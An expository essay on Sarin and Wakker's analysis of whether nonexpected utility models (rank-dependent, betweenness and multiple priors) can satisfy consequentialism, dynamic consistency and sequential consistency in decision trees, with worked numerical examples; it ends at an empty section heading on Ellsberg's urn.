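# Sarin and Wakker on consistent dynamic choice without expected utility

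## Decision trees and the case that consistent choice requires expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and decision theory. In this theory, an agent values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. People often choose differently, and economists have built nonexpected utility models, which are rules for valuing uncertain options that drop one of the theory's conditions.

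A long-standing objection to nonexpected utility models concerns decisions in which an agent makes a plan, learns something, and then has to carry the plan out. Critics argue that an agent who does not maximize expected utility will sometimes abandon its own plan, even though it has learned nothing it had not allowed for. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker (1998) asked which of these models avoid the objection. Much of the answer depends on the easily missed premise that the order in which uncertainties resolve makes no difference to the agent.

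### Independence and the sure-thing principle

The condition that nonexpected utility models drop comes in two versions, one for problems with known probabilities and one for problems without them.

When probabilities are known, the options are lotteries. P ≿ Q means that the agent finds lottery P at least as good as Q, and αP + (1−α)R is the lottery that yields a ticket for P with probability α and a ticket for R otherwise. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Formally, P ≿ Q exactly when αP + (1−α)R ≿ αQ + (1−α)R, for every R and every α above zero. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the classical theorem that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that complete, transitive and continuous preferences have an expected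 utility form if and only if they satisfy independence.

When probabilities are not given, the options are acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an event is a set of states. The sure-thing principle holds that if two acts give the same outcomes outside an event, those shared outcomes do not affect which act the agent prefers. More exactly, suppose f and g agree outside the event E, and f′ and g′ are the acts we get by replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes. Then f ≿ g exactly when f′ ≿ g′. An event for which this holds is separable, and the full principle requires every event to be separable.

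Leonard Savage made this condition the second postulate of his 1954 theory of subjective probability. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the name "sure-thing principle" for an informal dominance idea that motivates the postulate, though writers on dynamic choice usually mean the postulate itself. Independence and the sure-thing principle are closely related, and Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, say the main difference is whether the framework comes with probabilities.

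### Folding back a tree

A decision tree shows the choices and events in a decision problem in the order they occur. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node an uncertain event determines the next branch. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff. A plan specifies one branch at every choice node the agent might reach.

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes a walk in the Lake District. With a waterproof, the day is worth 10 units of utility if it rains and 15 if it stays dry; without one, it is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. Before deciding about the waterproof, the walker can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast, which costs 1 unit. The example has no probabilities, so suppose that the forecast is equally likely to be for rain or dry weather, and that each forecast is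 right 80% of the time.

Folding back starts from the end of the tree. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10 and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 19 = 7, so the walker would take it, and 10 replaces everything beyond that node. After a forecast of dry weather, taking it is worth 13 and leaving it is worth 16, so the walker would leave it, and the value there is 16. Buying the paper is therefore an even chance of 10 or 16, worth 13. Without the paper, the chance of rain is one half and either choice is worth 12.5, so the walker should buy the paper.

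Folding back does not require expected utility. An agent with some other model can replace each late part of the tree with its certainty equivalent (the sure amount the agent judges equally good) and then move one step back. In their short 1994 note *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker identify two assumptions behind this procedure. The agent must evaluate each late node without considering its neighbours, and must use those same evaluations when deciding at the earlier node.

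The first of these assumptions is consequentialism, under which choice at a point in the tree depends only on what can still happen, not on branches that did not occur. An agent who satisfies this assumption makes the same choice in the same subtree, whatever larger tree contains it. Consequentialism in this sense is unrelated to the ethical doctrine that judges acts by their results.

The other condition is dynamic consistency, which means that the plan the agent prefers at the start is still the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Plans can't be observed directly, so Etchart-Vincent defines the condition in terms of choices. The agent also faces a twin tree, where the events come in the same order but it must commit to every choice at the outset. It is dynamically consistent if it chooses the same way in both trees.

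The remaining condition in the debate is reduction, which folding back does not presuppose. Under reduction, an agent is indifferent between trees that give the same outcomes in the same states, or with the same probabilities, regardless of the order in which the uncertainties are resolved. When the probabilities are known, the agent can multiply them, so a 25% chance of getting an 80% chance of a prize counts as a 20% chance of the prize.

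### A plan that reverses

An agent that satisfies consequentialism and reduction but violates independence will break its own plans in some tree. For example, an agent might have utility that is linear in money and value a chance p of winning a prize, with nothing otherwise, at w(p) times the prize, where w(0.20) = 0.26, w(0.25) = 0.30 and w(0.80) = 0.60. This is a simple case of rank-dependent utility, a family of models in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes.

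The agent chooses 3000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4000, because it values the gamble at only 0.60 × 4000 = 2400. But it chooses a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000, because it values the first at 1040 and the second at 900.

No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice requires u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000). The second requires 0.20 u(4000) > 0.25 u(3000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 u(4000) > u(3000). The lower-probability pair mixes each original option, at α = 0.25, with a sure outcome of nothing, so the agent has violated independence.

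The pattern is known from experiments as the common ratio effect. Nebout and Dubois tested it in *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) with lotteries that resolve in several stages, and found that the size of the probabilities is an important factor in whether people violate reduction.

The choice can be placed in a decision tree that starts with a chance node. The agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing, which ends the problem, and a 25% chance of reaching a choice node, where it can take 3000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4000.

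Before any uncertainty is resolved, the agent compares two plans. By reduction, planning to take the sure money amounts to a 25% chance of 3000, and planning to gamble amounts to a 20% chance of 4000. The agent values these at 900 and 1040, so it plans to gamble. If the chance event then turns out favorably, the agent reaches the choice node. By consequentialism, the 75% risk it has avoided no longer counts, so it faces the original choice and takes the 3000. It has reversed its plan even though it has learned only what the plan already took into account.

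The agent could escape by giving up any one of the three conditions. Suppose it gives up reduction and folds back. The gamble at the choice node has a certainty equivalent of 2400, so at the start the plan to gamble is worth 0.30 × 2400 = 720, while the plan to take the money is still worth 900. The agent plans to take the 3000 and does take it. But it no longer treats one draw and two as equivalent, because it values a 20% chance of 4000 at 1040 when the chance comes in a single draw and at 720 when it comes in two.

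Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied compound independence, which lets an agent replace a second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent. Together with reduction and continuity, it implies expected utility. But either compound independence or reduction, without the other, is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries.

### What a fixed tree implies

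The example shows a conflict for one set of weights. We can see what consequentialism and dynamic consistency imply in general from a tree whose first stage reveals whether an event E has occurred. Let f and g agree outside E, and let f′ and g′ also agree outside E. On E, let f′ match f and g′ match g. Write ≿ for the agent's ranking at the start and ≿ᴇ for its ranking after it learns that E has occurred. The proof has three steps and follows Lapied and Toquebeuf's *Consistent Dynamic Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (2007).

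1. Since f and g differ only if E occurs, dynamic consistency gives f ≿ g exactly when f ≿ᴇ g.
2. Once E has occurred, f and f′ offer the same prospects, and so do g and g′. By consequentialism, f ≿ᴇ g exactly when f′ ≿ᴇ g′.
3. Since f′ and g′ also differ only if E occurs, dynamic consistency gives f′ ≿ᴇ g′ exactly when f′ ≿ g′.

Together, the steps show that f ≿ g exactly when f′ ≿ g′, which is the sure-thing principle for E. Decision theorists often sum this up by saying that consequentialism and dynamic consistency imply the sure-thing principle. Lapied and Toquebeuf object that this summary overstates the result when the tree is given and fixed. The proof needs a node at which the agent has learned E and nothing more, and steps 1 and 3 don't apply if the tree has no such node.

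The 1994 note illustrates the gap with an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small, which makes four states. Suppose the vendor learns the weather first and the crowd size second. The proof then covers the events "warm" and "cold" but not "big crowd", because the vendor never knows the size of the crowd without knowing the weather.

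A vendor could use that freedom to give warm and cold weather equal weight but be cautious about crowds. Once the weather is known, this vendor would value its position at 0.6 times the worse of the two remaining profits plus 0.4 times the better. Suppose the vendor compares four acts.

| Act | Warm, big | Warm, small | Cold, big | Cold, small | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
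| g | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 18 |
| f′ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| g′ | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 47 |

The acts f and g differ only if the crowd is big, and the vendor prefers f. Raising the profit in the cold, small-crowd state from 0 to 100 in both acts gives f′ and g′. This changes only a profit the two acts share, yet the vendor prefers g′ to f′, so the sure-thing principle fails for "big crowd". The vendor still satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency in this tree, so it will never reverse a plan. Its value at each weather node depends only on the profits still possible there, and an improvement at either node raises the value of the whole plan.

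### Changing the order of events

Suppose the vendor must also treat the order of events as irrelevant. If it learns the crowd size first and the weather second, and again folds back, the three-step proof also applies to "big crowd" and "small crowd". Because the vendor must rank acts the same way in both trees, a single ranking has to make all four events separable: warm, cold, big and small.

That is enough to make every event separable. A theorem W. M. Gorman published in 1968 shows that, under mild conditions, if two separable events overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their overlap, the part of each outside the other, and those two parts combined are also separable. "Warm" and "big crowd" overlap in a single state. Applying the theorem to them, and then to the other overlapping pairs, shows that every combination of the four states is separable. Sarin and Wakker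 therefore observe in the note that folding back, plus the freedom to interchange consecutive event nodes, implies independence.

The cautious vendor fails the new requirement. An act that pays 100 in warm weather and nothing in cold is worth 50 to the vendor if the weather resolves first. If the crowd resolves first and the vendor still uses equal weights at the first stage and caution at the second, the same act is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40.

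It matters that the proof uses both orders, because Sarin and Wakker show that collapsing two stages into one is harmless by itself. Let x₁ and x₂ be the warm-weather profits and x₃ and x₄ the cold-weather ones. The vendor can use almost any functions V₂ at the warm node, V₃ at the cold node and V₁ at the start, and value the whole tree as V₁(V₂(x₁, x₂), V₃(x₃, x₄)). The formula only has to be continuous and increasing. If the vendor applies the same formula to a tree in which all four states resolve at once, the two trees agree. The restriction comes from requiring the reordered tree to agree too.

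If every event is separable, a sum φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + φ₄(x₄) represents the agent's preferences, with a possibly different function for each state. This is slightly weaker than expected utility, which also requires an assumption that relates the functions to one another, such as known probabilities with the usual symmetry conditions. Sarin and Wakker regard the difference as small, and it is hard to disagree, because nonexpected utility models exist mainly to allow interactions between mutually exclusive events, and the sum already rules those out.

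### The same premise in other theorems

Other derivations of expected utility from choice in trees rely on the same freedom to rearrange them, under different names. The most influential is Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem. What Hammond calls "consistency" is roughly what later writers call consequentialism, while his "consequentialism" is the stronger demand that people choose the same consequences in any two trees that offer the same possible consequences. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond's explanation of this demand, that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant". This implies that the order of events is irrelevant.

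Hammond also assumes that the agent has a way of behaving in every finite decision tree, so the proof can always use reordered trees. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) keeps this assumption and again derives independence and a form of the sure-thing principle from behaviour across an unrestricted domain of finite trees. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* (Hammond and Zank 2013) separates the single hypothesis into parts, one of which is the reduction of sequential choice.

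For lotteries with known probabilities, the premise is explicit. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved that if an agent satisfies consequentialism and reduction, then dynamic consistency is equivalent to independence. Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, proved that given dynamic consistency and either one of the other two conditions, the remaining condition is equivalent to independence. A nonexpected utility agent can therefore satisfy any two of the three conditions, but not all three.

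Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from consequentialism and dynamic consistency. It assumes no probabilities in advance and has no separate axiom of reduction, so the reduction premise is harder to spot. Lapied and Toquebeuf attribute the strength of the result to its domain. Ghirardato imposes the two conditions for every event, as if the agent might learn any event first, whereas a fixed tree would supply only a few events. Ghirardato acknowledges that this amounts to a subjective version of reduction.

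The argument in the 1994 note requires the least. It does not involve multiplying probabilities, and it works with as few as four states. Sarin and Wakker also defend the premise there, arguing that when no decision falls between two events, the order in which an analyst draws them is arbitrary, so a recommendation should not depend on it. They allow that order could matter in experimental psychology, where it might affect how a subject perceives the problem.

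That defence is persuasive for the ice-cream vendor, who has nothing to do between learning the weather and learning the crowd. It is less persuasive when the sequence is part of the agent's situation and the agent cares about it. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss people who value having a fair chance, or knowing what their chances are. Such people can reasonably care about when uncertainty resolves. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that these attitudes can justify departures from reduction, and sometimes from consequentialism too.

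In 1998, four years after the note, Sarin and Wakker took up problems of this kind, where the exact sequence of decisions and events matters to the decision maker. They hold the order of events fixed and do not assume reduction. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency then guarantee the sure-thing principle only for events that the agent learns along the way, which leaves some room for nonexpected utility. Sarin and Wakker ask which of the well-known models remain possible if they also require sequential consistency, which says that an agent who adopts a family of models should stay within it throughout.

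## Sequential consistency and the limit on rank-dependent and betweenness models

With the order of events fixed, the ice-cream vendor could be cautious about crowds in warm weather, reckless about them in cold weather, and follow a third rule when weighing warm against cold, and still carry out every plan. Sequential consistency removes much of this freedom, because the agent's chosen family of models must also fit how the agent values the whole problem in a single stage.

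### Staying within a family

With E for warm weather and N for cold, and the big-crowd profit first in each pair, folding back the vendor's tree gives

W(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = V(Vᴇ(x₁, x₂), Vɴ(x₃, x₄)).

Vᴇ and Vɴ are the certainty equivalents at the two weather nodes, V combines them at the start, and W is the value of the same act when all four states resolve at once. Lapied and Toquebeuf's formulation of the condition requires that if V, Vᴇ and Vɴ all belong to the same family, W belongs to it too. The weights may differ from node to node, but the type of rule must be the same.

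The Hurwicz criterion, which values an option at a fixed weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, is a simple family that fails sequential consistency. Suppose the vendor is cautious about both weather and crowds, and values every node at 0.6 times the worse value plus 0.4 times the better. The act (10, 0 | 6, 3), where the bar separates warm weather from cold, is worth 4 if it is warm and 4.2 if it is cold, so it is worth 4.08 at the start. The act (10, 0 | 10, 0) is worth 4 in either weather, so it is worth 4 at the start. But both acts have a best outcome of 10 and a worst of 0, so any Hurwicz rule applied to all four states at once must value them equally and therefore cannot match W.

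This vendor never abandons a plan, so its fault differs in kind from the reversals that the other two conditions rule out. According to the paper's abstract in Wakker's online publication list, *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, all three conditions are relevant to prescriptive decision making, meaning advice about how to choose. The reasoning behind sequential consistency is presumably that someone who accepts the axioms of a family of models as principles for choosing under uncertainty should also accept them for the whole problem, since that is a choice under uncertainty too. This demand is reasonable, but it seems weaker than the demand that an agent not break its own plans.

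Sarin and Wakker's version of sequential consistency requires only that the single-stage rule come from the same family as the rules used in folding back, but some writers require more. Lapied and Toquebeuf's "model consistency" also applies in the other direction, from the single-stage valuation to the valuations at each node. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, formalizes sequential consistency by adapting the law of iterated expectation, so that folding back with a rule must give the same value as applying the same rule once to the whole act.

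### Capacities and the Choquet integral

When probabilities are not given, the rank-dependent family takes the form of Choquet expected utility. A capacity ν represents the agent's beliefs by assigning a number to every event. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than any event it contains. Unlike a probability, a capacity need not be additive, so the numbers for two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the number for their union.

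To value an act, the agent ranks the states from best outcome to worst. The weight on an outcome is the capacity of all the states down to and including that one, minus the capacity of the states above it. If Aᵢ is the set of the i best states and xᵢ is the outcome in the i-th best, the value is the Choquet integral

Σᵢ [ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁)] u(xᵢ).

Suppose warm and cold weather each have capacity 0.4 and utility is linear. A bet that pays 10 if it is warm is worth 4, and so is one that pays 10 if it is cold. The capacities sum to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to whichever weather has the worse outcome. This is how the model represents caution about ambiguity (uncertainty without known probabilities).

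An act's outcomes affect the weights only through how they rank the states, so each state's weight stays the same as long as that ranking does.

### Why the first stage must be additive

Now suppose the vendor is cautious about the weather, with capacity 0.4 for each kind, but treats the two crowd sizes as equally likely. The vendor considers the act (10, 0 | 6, y), where y is between 0 and 6.

The warm-weather node is worth 5 and the cold-weather node is worth 3 + y/2. When y is below 4, cold weather is the worse event and gets a weight of 0.6, so the act is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (3 + y/2) = 3.8 + 0.3y. When y is above 4, cold weather is the better event and gets a weight of 0.4, so the act is worth 4.2 + 0.2y. The weight on y drops from 0.3 to 0.2 even though the ranking of the four profits stays 10 > 6 > y > 0. A Choquet integral over the four states can't represent this, because it would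 keep the weight on y constant as long as the ranking didn't change.

A curved utility function can't account for the difference, because the vendor also reverses a preference that every Choquet model holds fixed. Suppose the vendor chooses between (11, 0 | z, 3) and (10, 0 | z, 4), where z is the profit in cold weather with a big crowd. If z is 5, the acts are worth 4.6 and 4.7, so the vendor prefers the second. If z is 8, they are worth 5.5 and 5.4, so the vendor prefers the first. In a Choquet model, changing z could not reverse the preference, because z is common to both acts and all four acts rank the states in the same order.

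Acts are comonotonic if they rank the states in the same order. Rank-dependent models give up the general sure-thing principle but keep it for comonotonic acts, a condition Wakker describes as common to the whole family. The vendor violates this condition, so no rank-dependent model can represent the vendor's single-stage preferences, whatever the utility function or capacity.

This happens because the two *events* changed order in the ranking while the four *states* did not. Cold weather has a total weight of 1 − ν(E) when it is the worse event and ν(N) when it is the better one. Changing y can move the vendor from one case to the other without reordering the states. A Choquet integral therefore requires the two weights to be equal, so ν(E) + ν(N) = 1.

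According to Sarin and Wakker's theorem, as Lapied and Toquebeuf restate it, a Choquet agent can fold back and stay within the Choquet family exactly when there is a utility function and a single capacity that is additive in the first stage. This means that ν(C ∪ D) = ν(C) + ν(D) for any event C inside E and any event D inside N. The capacity need not be additive inside E or inside N.

### What the last stage allows

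The vendor from the previous section, who gives warm and cold weather equal weight but is cautious about crowds, uses this freedom. Once the weather is known, each crowd size has capacity 0.4. The act (10, 0 | 6, 3) is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 if it is warm and 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 if it is cold. Its value at the start is the average of the two, 4.1.

For the single-stage valuation, each state has a capacity of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, each kind of weather has a capacity of 0.5, and the remaining capacities follow from the theorem's additivity rule.

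| State | Profit | Capacity of this state and all better ones | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, big crowd | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cold, big crowd | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cold, small crowd | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Warm, small crowd | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The weighted sum is 2 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0 = 4.1, the same as before. The agreement holds for every act because the first stage only averages the two nodes, so it no longer matters which is better. The vendor is still not an expected utility maximizer, since the capacities of the two warm-weather states sum to 0.4, while warm weather itself has a capacity of 0.5.

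Additivity in the first stage also determines how the vendor should update its beliefs. Lapied and Toquebeuf list three rules for updating a capacity: Bayes' rule, the Dempster–Shafer rule and full Bayesian updating. The rules generally give different results, but here all three reduce to dividing by the capacity of the event learned. After warm weather, the capacity of a big crowd therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

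With more than two stages, only the final one can depart from expected utility. Suppose that after the crowd arrives, the vendor learns whether its freezer has kept working, which affects its profit and has even odds whatever the crowd size. The part of the tree that follows warm weather is now a two-stage problem, with an ambiguous crowd first and even odds second. It has the same form as the weather-cautious vendor's problem and fails for the same reason. The vendor's attitude to crowds was acceptable before the freezer stage was added and has not changed, so it is hard to see this restriction as a principle of rationality.

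A later theorem appears to put the restriction at the opposite end. Grant, Eichberger and Kelsey (2004) prove in *CEU preferences and dynamic consistency* that, for a fixed information structure and a convex (cautious) capacity, dynamic consistency holds if and only if beliefs are additive over the "final stage". Lapied and Toquebeuf interpret this as allowing ambiguity aversion in the earlier stages. But consequentialism and dynamic consistency impose the sure-thing principle on every event the agent learns along the way, which makes a Choquet agent's capacity additive across those events. The theorems agree if "final stage" means the finest set of events the agent learns about before the payoff, with ambiguity remaining inside each event. This reading seems better, since the other would allow the weather-cautious vendor.

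### Betweenness models

In a betweenness model, a probability mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of them. Its indifference curves are therefore straight, as in expected utility, but they need not be parallel. Chew, Dekel and Gul developed versions of the idea between 1983 and 1991.

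The abstract printed with *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* says that betweenness and rank-dependent models permit a departure from expected utility "in at most one stage". The abstract in Wakker's list specifies "either the first stage or the last stage" and calls this puzzling. Rank-dependent models permit the departure only in the last stage. Betweenness models seem to permit it only in the first, judging by a simple version of betweenness for problems without given probabilities.

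If utility is again linear, mixing two acts averages their profits state by state. Betweenness then lets the weights on the states vary with the value of the whole act, but the weights must be the same for all acts of equal value, because otherwise the indifference surfaces would bend.

Suppose the vendor departs from expected utility in the last stage, so that its weights on the two crowd sizes in warm weather vary with the value of the warm-weather node. If warm-weather profits rise and cold-weather profits fall by amounts that leave the value of the whole act unchanged, the crowd weights still change, which violates betweenness.

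Now suppose it departs from expected utility in the first stage. It treats the crowd sizes as equally likely, but its weight on warm weather falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the value of the whole act rises from 0 to 10. The weather weights are now the same for all acts of equal value, and each state gets half the weight of its weather. The single-stage valuation is a betweenness model of the same kind. Adding stages does not help, because everything after the first stage can be treated as one long last stage, which must follow expected utility.

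The two families therefore allow opposite things, and neither allowance has much to do with when an agent might have reason to be cautious. Rank-dependent weights depend on the order of the states, which can stay the same when early events change places. In betweenness models, the weights depend on the value of the whole act, which an agent at a late node does not consider.

### Whether one stage is enough

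Lapied and Toquebeuf, citing a corollary in the 1998 paper, describe the rank-dependent allowance as covering problems where the first-stage events are unambiguous but the second-stage events may be ambiguous. For example, a fair coin might decide which of two urns an agent draws from, when the agent does not know what either urn contains. The agent can follow expected utility for the coin and be cautious about the urns.

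The order can just as easily be reversed, with an agent drawing from an urn of unknown composition to determine which of two fair-coin bets it will face. David Schmeidler's 1989 formulation of Choquet expected utility also uses this order, in which an ambiguous state resolves first and a lottery with known odds follows. An agent who is cautious about the urn and neutral about the coin then values each stage sensibly, but no Choquet integral over the four combined outcomes reproduces its preferences. Which of these agents satisfies sequential consistency depends on whether the urn or the coin comes first.

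The allowance permits even less when all the probabilities are known. Suppose the vendor's four states are equally likely and its weights may depend only on probabilities and ranks. "Warm" and "big crowd" both have probability one half, so they must have the same capacity. The additivity rule makes the capacity of "big crowd" the sum of the capacities of its two states, one warm and one cold. The capacity of "warm" must therefore also be the sum of its two states' capacities, which rules out the vendor's caution about crowds. The betweenness vendor has no more freedom, because it must give equally likely states equal weight and so keep its weight on warm weather at one half.

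When probabilities are known, reduction applies again. A rule that looks only at probabilities can't distinguish a small crowd in warm weather from a big crowd in cold weather, so it can't treat learning the weather first differently from learning the crowd size first. Lapied and Toquebeuf prove the corresponding result for capacities. If a Choquet agent who meets the other conditions is also indifferent to the order of events, it maximizes expected utility at every stage. The one-stage allowance therefore offers little to the agent in the common ratio example, who departed from expected utility when the odds were known.

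One could try to save rank-dependent utility by limiting the acts an agent compares. Stomper and Vierø (2015) do this for known probabilities in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, with the valuation of investment options in mind. They consider only comonotonic acts and ask when an agent can value an act by folding back while its updated preferences remain rank-dependent. This requires that every outcome that might follow one event be at least as good as every outcome that might follow the other, and that the agent update its weights in one particular way.

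For example, suppose four states are equally likely, and the weight on each outcome is the squared probability of getting that outcome or a worse one, minus the squared probability of getting a worse one. An act pays 0 or 2 after bad news and 6 or 10 after good news. The single-stage weights, from worst to best, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the act is worth 6.625. Folding back gives the same value if the agent uses weights of 1/4 and 3/4 after bad news, 5/12 and 7/12 after good news, and 1/4 and 3/4 at the start. The good-news node can never become worse than the bad-news node, so the switch that caused trouble for the weather-cautious vendor can't occur. But the agent must weigh the same even odds differently depending on the news it has received. Stomper and Vierø consider their conditions so restrictive that they call the theorem an impossibility result.

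The abstract in Wakker's list concludes that economists should either develop new nonexpected utility models or return to expected utility. The abstract printed with the article also covers the multiple priors model and reports that this model can satisfy all three conditions.

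## Why the multiple priors model can keep all three conditions

The multiple priors model represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, or priors, where expected utility uses only one. The agent works out an act's expected utility under every prior in the set and values the act at the lowest result. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the model its axioms in 1989, and many economists call it maxmin expected utility. For a set C and an act with outcome xᵢ in state sᵢ, the value is

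min over π in C of Σᵢ π(sᵢ) u(xᵢ).

The set of priors is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. If it has only one member, the model reduces to expected utility.

Sarin and Wakker showed that an agent who uses the multiple priors model in a tree with a fixed order of events can satisfy consequentialism, dynamic consistency and sequential consistency at once. Such an agent can be cautious at every stage, unlike a rank-dependent or betweenness agent.

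### How the minimum splits by stage

Suppose the ice-cream vendor has linear utility and only a rough idea of the odds. Let a be the chance of warm weather, p the chance of a big crowd if it is warm, and q the chance of a big crowd if it is cold. Each chance has its own range, and the vendor's set of priors includes every combination of values from the three ranges. Folding back gives

min over a of [ a · min over p of (p x₁ + (1−p) x₂) + (1−a) · min over q of (q x₃ + (1−q) x₄) ].

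Since neither a nor 1 − a can be negative, the expression in square brackets is lowest when each weather node has its lowest value, whatever a is. The vendor therefore gets the same answer by minimizing over all three chances at once:

min over a, p and q of [ a p x₁ + a(1−p) x₂ + (1−a) q x₃ + (1−a)(1−q) x₄ ].

The four coefficients are the probabilities of the four states, so this is a multiple priors valuation of the whole act in a single stage. In a longer tree, the same step applies at each stage, from the last back to the first.

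For example, let all three chances range from 0.4 to 0.6. The act (10, 0 | 6, 3) is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 if it is warm and 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 if it is cold. Warm weather is worse, so the minimum at the start gives it a probability of 0.6, and the act is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 4.08. In a single stage, the minimizing prior gives the four states probabilities of 0.24, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.24, and the act is worth 2.4 + 0 + 0.96 + 0.72 = 4.08, the same value.

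If the last profit falls from 3 to 1, the cold-weather node is worth only 3. Cold weather is now worse and gets probability 0.6, so the probability of cold weather with a small crowd rises from 0.24 to 0.36. The four profits are still in the same order, and a Choquet integral can't reweight the states unless that order changes. This is why a vendor who uses a Choquet integral could not be cautious about the weather.

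The Hurwicz vendor in the previous section also valued this act at 4.08. The values match because a probability range of 0.4 to 0.6 over two branches puts a weight of 0.6 on the worse one, as the Hurwicz rule did. The vendor therefore fails sequential consistency as a user of the Hurwicz criterion and satisfies it as a user of multiple priors, even though its choices are the same. Whether an agent satisfies the condition depends partly on how we classify its rule, and any agent satisfies it if the family of rules is broad enough. This is a reason to give sequential consistency less weight than the other two conditions, which concern only what the agent does.

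### Rectangular sets

The derivation works because the three chances vary independently. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set of priors with this property rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by taking the chances of the first-stage events from one prior and the conditional chances within each event from any others.

Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with observing, in a less general setting, that a rectangular set of priors guarantees dynamic consistency. They also prove the converse. If an agent follows the multiple priors model at every node and ignores branches that did not occur, its preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. The theorem assumes that information arrives in a fixed order, and a set that is rectangular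 for one order may not be for another.

Rectangularity does not limit how cautious the agent can be about the next step. The agent can have any range of chances at each node, and exactly one rectangular set will match them all. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that rises or falls by one each period, when the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval around one half. If the same interval applies in every period, whatever has happened before, the set is rectangular. They consider dynamic consistency unproblematic in such settings, which are common in macroeconomics and finance.

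### Whether the first stage needs a single prior

In their 2007 paper, Lapied and Toquebeuf dispute the theorem. They argue that a multiple priors agent can satisfy all the conditions only if its priors all assign the same probabilities to the first-stage events. If they are right, the multiple priors model faces the same restriction as Choquet expected utility.

In their proof, they compare acts that put the outcomes in the same order and assume that the same prior minimizes expected utility for all of them. This is true for some sets of priors, including those for which the model coincides with Choquet expected utility under a convex capacity, but not in general. When the vendor's last profit fell from 3 to 1, the minimizing prior changed even though the order of the profits did not. The proof therefore derives the Choquet restriction from an assumed property of the Choquet model.

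Their numerical example has a similar problem. It starts from two priors and all mixtures of them.

| | Chance of E | Chance of s₁ given E | Chance of s₃ given not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second prior | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The act (1, 2 | 3, 4) is worth 2.08 by folding back but 2.2 in a single stage, because folding back uses probabilities of 0.6 for E, 0.8 within E and 0.6 outside it, and no prior in the set combines all three. Lapied and Toquebeuf conclude that the two priors must give E the same probability. But enlarging the set to make it rectangular also lowers the single-stage value to 2.08, and the priors can still give E different probabilities.

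Their own remedy is to set the chance of E at 0.5 in both priors, and they then report a value of 2.3 by both methods. But the lowest value under either prior, or any mixture of them, is 2.4. They get 2.3 in a single stage only by using the first prior inside E and the second outside it, so they too have made the set rectangular.

Lapied and Toquebeuf do not repeat the claim about a single first-stage prior in the abstracts of their later work. In *Atemporal non-expected utility preferences, dynamic consistency and consequentialism* (2010), they say that nonexpected utility models can be consistent in a dynamic setting and collapse into expected utility only in an atemporal one. Another working paper with the 2007 title, *Consistent dynamic choice and non-expected utility preferences*, derives the collapse from consequentialism together with a form of reduction.

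The theorem for multiple priors also explains why the 1998 paper, *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, has two abstracts with opposite conclusions. The printed abstract says the multiple priors result removes the argument that nonexpected utility models cannot be used consistently in dynamic choice. The abstract in Wakker's publication list and the University of Amsterdam's record covers only two-stage problems and omits multiple priors, so it could call for new models or a return to expected utility. It probably comes from an earlier draft.

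The published conclusion is correct as a reply to a claim about all nonexpected utility models, since one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. But economists adopted multiple priors largely to describe a particular kind of caution about unknown odds, and a consistent agent can't always keep that caution.

### The cost in Ellsberg's urn

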